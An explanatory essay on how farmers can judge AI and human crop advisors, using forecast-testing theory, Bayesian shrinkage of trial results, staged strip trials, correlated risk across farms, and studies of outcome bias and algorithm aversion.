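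This result doesn't apply to the tests of skill against climatology, because they aren't fair in Sandroni's sense. If the true chance of late rains really is 40% every year, an advisor who knows this and says so will fail to beat climatology. That seems acceptable, since such an advisor has nothing to tell the farmer about the coming season. But failing the test doesn't prove that the advisor's probabilities were wrong.

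Later work extended Sandroni's result to tests without a fixed end date that use only the outcomes and the forecasts the advisor actually made. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) avoids this result by requiring the advisor to state at the start what they would forecast after every possible sequence of outcomes. No human advisor could do this for more than a few seasons, but an evaluator could in principle get the answers from a frozen AI model by feeding it invented histories.

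The test has little practical use so far, though. In its basic form, it needs infinitely many outcomes to reach a verdict. A modified version can reject an advisor in finite time, but there is no limit on how long that might take. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that it would probably catch an ignorant advisor, and they don't recommend relying on it.

### Comparing advisors with each other

It is harder for an ignorant advisor to do well when a knowledgeable one is forecasting the same events. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares two advisors by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one advisor gave to everything that happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. The same ratio favoured B over A by 8.4 to 1 after five seasons.

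If one advisor states the true probabilities, the chance that a rival ever gets ahead by 20 to 1 is at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality, the result behind e-values, and holds for any number of seasons and any strategy the rival uses, including a random one. But if the rival's forecasts are nearly as good, telling the two apart may take decades. If both advisors are ignorant, the test may still favour one of them, so the comparison should also include climatology.

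*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes another comparison, Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration, which checks each advisor's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. The next table does this for the ten seasons of advisors A and B.

| A's forecast of late rains | B's forecast of late rains | Seasons | Late rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
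| 60% | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95% | 3 | 2 |

Advisor A looked perfectly calibrated when judged alone. But in the five seasons when A said 20%, the rains were late only once, in the season when B said 95%. This suggests that B knew something A didn't, although one season is very weak evidence. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an advisor who states the true probabilities is certain to pass this comparison test whatever the other advisors do, but their proof assumes an infinite record. Yearly forecasts produce a short record, and even two advisors who each use only two probabilities split it into four small groups.

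An evaluator comparing advisors also has to stop them from copying each other. Foster and Hart's work on calibeating shows that someone who knows nothing about the weather can eventually do at least as well as a forecaster by copying the forecaster's predictions and correcting them using past frequencies, as a farmer might correct B's. If the forecaster is overconfident, as B seems to be, the copier will get the better Brier score. The evaluator should therefore collect all the forecasts before showing any of them to the other advisors.

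## Deciding how far to rely on the advisor

Suppose a trial finds that following an advisor adds 0.3 t/ha. Whether a farmer should rely on that advisor depends on how precise the trial was, what the farmer already had reason to expect, how much a mistake would cost and whether the farmer could undo it. If trials kept showing the same gain, one year of results could be enough to justify one decision, while another decision might need more than 40 years.

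### Allowing for luck in a good result

A prior describes what the evaluator expects before seeing the results. Suppose the true gains from different advisors follow a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 t/ha, so half of all advisors do harm. When a trial finds a large gain, part of it is probably luck.

To work out how much, let g be the advisor's true gain, x the gain in the trial and s the standard error. Let the prior have centre m and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the prior probability of each possible g by the probability of seeing x if that g were true. Both are normal curves, so the product is proportional to

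exp(−(g − m)²/2τ² − (x − g)²/2s²)

Collecting the terms in g gives another normal curve, with

Expected true gain = m + w(x − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

and a standard deviation of s√w. This is shrinkage: it pulls the result towards the prior average, and pulls harder when the trial is less precise. The table applies it to an observed gain of 0.3 t/ha, using the standard errors of three of the trial designs compared earlier.

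| Trial | Standard error | Weight on the trial (w) | Expected true gain | Chance that the true gain is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 1 year | 0.46 t/ha | 16% | 0.05 t/ha | 60% |
| 50 sites, 1 year | 0.21 t/ha | 48% | 0.14 t/ha | 84% |
| 10 sites, 5 years | 0.12 t/ha | 74% | 0.22 t/ha | 98% |

A different prior can change these answers a lot. Someone who thinks advisors hardly differ (a standard deviation of 0.05 t/ha) would expect a gain of 0.02 t/ha after the 50-site trial and put the chance of a positive gain at 63%. Someone whose prior has the original spread but is centred on a gain of 0.1 t/ha would expect 0.20 t/ha and put the chance at 91%.

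### Where a prior for a new AI model can come from

If several similar advisors have been through trials, the evaluator can estimate the prior from their results. Suppose the observed gains have a standard deviation of 0.29 t/ha, and each has a standard error of 0.21. Luck accounts for 0.21² of the variance, which leaves 0.29² − 0.21² = 0.04 for the true gains, or a standard deviation of 0.2 t/ha. This estimate can be wrong if the collection of trials is incomplete, and suppliers may not have published those with poor results.

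For a new farm chatbot, the closest evidence probably comes from older phone services. The yield gain was 1.7% in the Odisha trial and averaged 4% in the review that Cole and colleagues cite. On a farm that yields 3 t/ha, those are gains of 0.05 and 0.12 t/ha, so a prior centred slightly above zero seems reasonable. But human experts wrote the advice in Odisha, and the 1.7% is an average that includes farmers who ignored it. The evaluator can also use results from the chatbot's previous version, with a wider prior to allow for changes between versions. If the chatbot fails a knowledge test or contradicts itself, the evaluator should lower the prior's centre.

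Crop simulators can simulate many seasons quickly. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes an AI agronomist that connects language models to APSIM, a crop growth simulator. In ten simulated years of maize in India's Mandya region, its plans significantly outperformed a fixed package of standard practices. This is weak evidence about real fields, because the system used the simulator to improve its plans, and a plan can score well because of errors in the simulator. Simulators also tend to leave out much of what goes wrong on farms, such as pests and late deliveries.

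A single field result should barely move the prior. In the 2024 Nebraska contest, the plots that ChatGPT probably managed yielded 0.6 t/ha more than the median competitor's. Adding the assumed variation between years and sites to the plot error gives a standard error of about 0.7 t/ha, so this result gets a weight of 7% and raises the expected gain from 0 to only 0.04 t/ha. The same plots yielded 1.0 t/ha less than the university's benchmark farm. The benchmark's average also came from only three plots, so that comparison gets a weight of about 5% and would lower the expected gain from 0 to about −0.05 t/ha.

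These sources won't give a farmer a single correct prior. The farmer can try a sceptical prior and a hopeful one, and if both lead to the same decision, there is no need to choose between them.

### How sure the farmer needs to be

Suppose following the advice gains G if it is good and loses L if it is bad. Following pays on average when the probability that it is good exceeds

L ÷ (L + G)

A farmer who stands to gain or lose the same amount by following the advice needs it to be more than 50% likely to be right. If the loss would be nine times the gain, that probability needs to be above 90%.

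L depends partly on whether the farmer can undo the choice. A wheat grower who picks a poor variety loses part of one harvest and can switch the next autumn. Someone who plants an orchard of the wrong variety may lose years of income and have to pay for replanting. Planting an orchard can often wait a year while more evidence comes in, and the delay may cost little by comparison.

The next table shows how many years of trials would be needed if the average gain stayed at 0.3 t/ha. It assumes ten sites with two replicates and the same variance components as before.

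| Prior for the true gain | 75% sure it is positive | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0.1, standard deviation 0.2 t/ha | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.2 t/ha | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |
| Centre −0.1, standard deviation 0.2 t/ha | 2 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.05 t/ha | 4 years | 9 years | 44 years |

Some uses of AI need hardly any track record. The Packer's *Farmers Don't Use AI for Answers — They Use It to Think Better* describes how Marc Arnusch, a Colorado farmer, asks ChatGPT and Grok for four or five options when he has too many to consider. A bad suggestion does him little harm because he still makes the choice, although he may never learn of a good option the chatbot left out. Rachael Sharp, who farms in South Carolina, enters her acreage and tank size and uses ChatGPT to calculate how much of a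 chemical to order. She has more to lose from a mistake, but she could check the arithmetic in a minute.

### Costs and rare losses

The expected gain from following advice, after shrinkage, has to exceed the cost of fees, extra inputs and the farmer's time. At AHDB's grain price of £140 a tonne, an observed gain of 0.3 t/ha is worth £42 per hectare. After shrinkage it is worth £7, £20 or £31, depending on which of the three trials produced it. If following the advice costs £35 per hectare, it looks profitable on the raw result, but the gain after shrinkage is less than the cost in all three cases.

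If following the advice costs £15, the 50-site trial gives enough evidence to expect it to be worthwhile on average, even though the result isn't statistically significant (P = 0.15). A significance test limits false alarms, but it doesn't include what the farmer would gain or lose by acting.

The average can also be the wrong guide when the advice carries a small risk of a large loss. Suppose an AI system tells a wheat grower to skip a fungicide spray. This saves £30 per hectare in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year disease costs the grower £400. The average gain is

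0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 400 = £8.50 per hectare

Now suppose the grower has £450 per hectare to cover living costs and next year's inputs, and a bad year would leave £50. A common way to account for the harm is to measure wellbeing by the logarithm of money, so that halving someone's money always does the same harm. By that measure, following the advice is as bad for this grower as a certain loss of £21 per hectare.

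Insurance can reverse the decision. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fungicide system from the chemical company BASF that comes with compensation if its recommendation fails. Suppose a similar policy costs £20 per hectare and pays 80% of the loss.

| Grower | Average change in income per hectare | Equivalent certain change |
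|---|---|---|
| £450 per hectare, uninsured | +£8.50 | −£21 |
| £450 per hectare, insured | +£4.50 | +£4 |
| £5,000 per hectare, uninsured | +£8.50 | +£8 |

Even if all three growers agreed about the advisor's competence, the first would still be right to spray and the other two to skip it.

The grower's own experience is unlikely to reveal the risk in time, since even 58 good years in a row wouldn't quite rule out a 5% yearly risk at 95% confidence. It makes more sense to ask what could go wrong and look for places where it already has, such as districts with a recent outbreak.

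### Starting on part of the land

The farmer can try most advice on a small area beside their usual practice and expand if it works. The evidence comes from comparing the strips, so following the advice on more land mainly increases the risk without adding much information.

The farmer also gets results for their own farm. Werner (2022), in *Design and analysis of field trials*, a manual for plant breeders, explains that repeating a trial within one environment improves the estimate only for that environment. This is a drawback for a breeder who wants a variety for a whole region, but the farmer only wants to know what works at home.

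Here is a five-year schedule for a farm with 100 ha of wheat. Each year the farmer compares four pairs of strips and subtracts the cost of following the advice from the gain.

| Year | Land under the advice | Rule at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 ha | If the average net gain so far is positive, expand to 50 ha. Otherwise stay at 10 ha. |
| 3–4 | 50 or 10 ha | If the four-year average is positive, expand to 95 ha. Otherwise stop. |
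| 5 | 95 ha or none | If following, keep 5 ha under the usual practice and review the average every year. |

With the earlier variance components, one year's comparison has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16/4) ≈ 0.41 t/ha. This leaves out the variation between sites because the decision concerns only one farm. The next table shows how the schedule would perform, on average, if the true net effect were a gain or a loss of 0.3 t/ha.

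| | Good advice (+0.3 t/ha) | Bad advice (−0.3 t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of expanding after year 2 | 85% | 15% |
| Chance of accepting after year 4 | 93% | 7% |
| Five-year result with the schedule | +£8,200 | −£2,500 |
| Five-year result if followed everywhere at once | +£21,000 | −£21,000 |
| Five-year result if never followed | £0 | £0 |

If good and bad advice are equally likely, the schedule earns about £2,900 on average, before the cost of weighing the strips, while both simpler policies earn nothing on average. But a farmer who starts out more than about 60% sure that the advice is good would earn more on average over the five years by following it everywhere at once. That farmer should still keep a comparison strip, and should be able to survive several years of losses.

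After year 4, wrongly accepting advice costs about £4,000 a year and wrongly rejecting it costs about £4,200, but a wrong rejection is likely to last longer. Suppose a farmer accepts bad advice after measuring an average gain of 0.1 t/ha. If the strips then show its true loss of 0.3 t/ha each year, the running average turns negative after two more seasons, and the mistake costs about £8,000. A farmer who rejects good advice and stops comparing gets no more evidence, so the mistake costs £42,000 over ten years. Keeping one strip under the rejected advice, or retrying it after a major update, cheaply protects against this.

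When bad advice could bankrupt the farm, a wrong acceptance is clearly worse, and the farmer should demand stronger evidence before each expansion.

Some events should override the yield figures. If the advisor recommends a banned pesticide or a dangerous dose, the farmer should stop following it that day. If the supplier replaces the AI model, the farmer should go back a stage. The schedule relies on only two checks in its first four years, but a farmer who wants the option to stop or expand after any harvest can use e-values to control false alarms.

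Writing these rules down before sowing is important because, after a dry summer with poor yields everywhere, a farmer may want to drop the advisor even if the strips where they followed the advice did better than the others.

### When thousands of farms follow the same model

When many farms rely on one model, they take on a risk that a farmer's own trial can't measure. A mistake in the model can affect all of them in the same season, whereas the mistakes of different advisors would partly cancel out across a region.

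Suppose errors in the advice typically change a farm's yield by 0.3 t/ha, and the errors on any two farms have correlation ρ. Across many farms, the typical error in the regional average is about 0.3 × √ρ. With ρ = 0.5, that is 0.21 t/ha, or 210,000 tonnes over a million hectares. If the errors were independent across 10,000 farms, it would be 0.003 t/ha, or 3,000 tonnes. The average farm does equally well in both cases, but a regional shortage can raise food prices and leave farmers with no neighbours able to help.

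Shared errors can also make insurance unreliable. Suppose 10,000 growers with 100 ha each buy the fungicide policy and together pay £20 million a year in premiums. If failures were independent, about 500 farms would claim each year, and their claims would total about £16 million and rarely exceed £18 million. If all the farms failed in the same years, claims would still average £16 million a year, but the insurer would owe £320 million, or 16 years of premiums, about once every 20 years. Severe disease would affect much of a region whoever gave the advice, but if growers used a variety of advisors, some would have sprayed.

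Nobody seems to have documented a failure on this scale from a farm chatbot, but several services are already large enough for one to matter. Farmer.Chat had answered over 1.5 million queries in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. Using two services may not protect a farmer much, because both could depend on the same language model or official guidelines.

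A service can limit the damage by giving a new version to a small random group of users for a season while the rest keep the old one. This also provides a fair comparison, though in only one season's weather. Once someone finds an error, a centralised supplier can correct it for every user at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of agronomists.

### How people judge advisors in practice

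People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. In another, a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests. The average rating was −0.07 when the later surgery succeeded and −1.30 when it failed.

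*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original study. Even people who said outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of about 0.6.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what information the decision-maker had. Farmers are often in that position, since an advisor rarely explains everything behind a recommendation, so a poor harvest should slightly lower a farmer's opinion of the advisor. A farmer who asks for the advisor's reasons and probabilities before sowing has less to infer from the harvest.

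Short streaks of success can persuade people even when skill is impossible. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice*, had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them. Each had five sealed predictions and could pay to read one before betting. The researchers distributed the predictions so that about half the students saw a correct one in the first round, a quarter saw two in a row, and so on. Students became willing to pay after a short streak. In terms of shrinkage, the prior for skill at predicting coin flips has a standard deviation of zero, so no streak should change the estimate of skill.

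Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of thought on intuition, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that whether an experienced person's intuition is reliable depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. An agronomist who has seen thousands of diseased leaves and their laboratory results may well recognise rust at a glance. The same agronomist's feeling about the best sowing date deserves less trust, because it rests on a few dozen harvests that mostly reflect the weather. A farmer's hunch about which advisor is better has the same weakness, however confident the farmer feels.

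Farmers also seem to hold AI to a higher standard than people. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse* (Massfeller, Hermann et al., 2025) surveyed 250 German farmers about advice on wheat fungicides. Most valued an AI tool as much as a human advisor only if it performed 11–30% better, or cost 21–56% less for equal performance. If the human advisor succeeds 90% of the time, even an 11% advantage would require the AI to succeed almost every time. The survey only covered success rates from 85% to 95%, so most of the 11–30% range is an extrapolation. The payments were also hypothetical.

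Massfeller and colleagues treat this aversion as a cognitive bias, but some of it could be reasonable. Most of the farmers reported good or excellent experiences with their human advisor and rather bad ones with earlier software, so they had different priors for the two. A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures were. The aversion may also depend on the task. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

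US surveys show that many farmers use AI without trusting it much. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that 48% of 166 producers used AI tools at least weekly, but only 24% fully or somewhat trusted the recommendations. In Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026), 52% of 400 farmers saw no meaningful benefit from AI or data-driven tools. Farmers can sensibly use a tool they distrust if they use it mainly for low-stakes work, and the most common use in the first survey was personal research and drafting.

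People accept AI advice more readily when a human is involved. In a choice experiment reported by the University of Vermont, American crop advisors preferred systems that support their judgement to ones that replace it. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 Ghanaian farmers strongly agreed that they trusted an AI diagnosis more when an extension officer had checked it. The extra trust is justified only if officers catch mistakes, which a survey of farmers can't establish. Most of the farmers also estimated that the service had saved most of their crop, but they had no untreated strip for comparison.

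In the survey of 166 producers, 62% said that real-world farm results would increase their trust in AI. This is a reasonable request if the results come from comparisons in the same season, but a supplier could also satisfy many of these producers with a few stories about good harvests.
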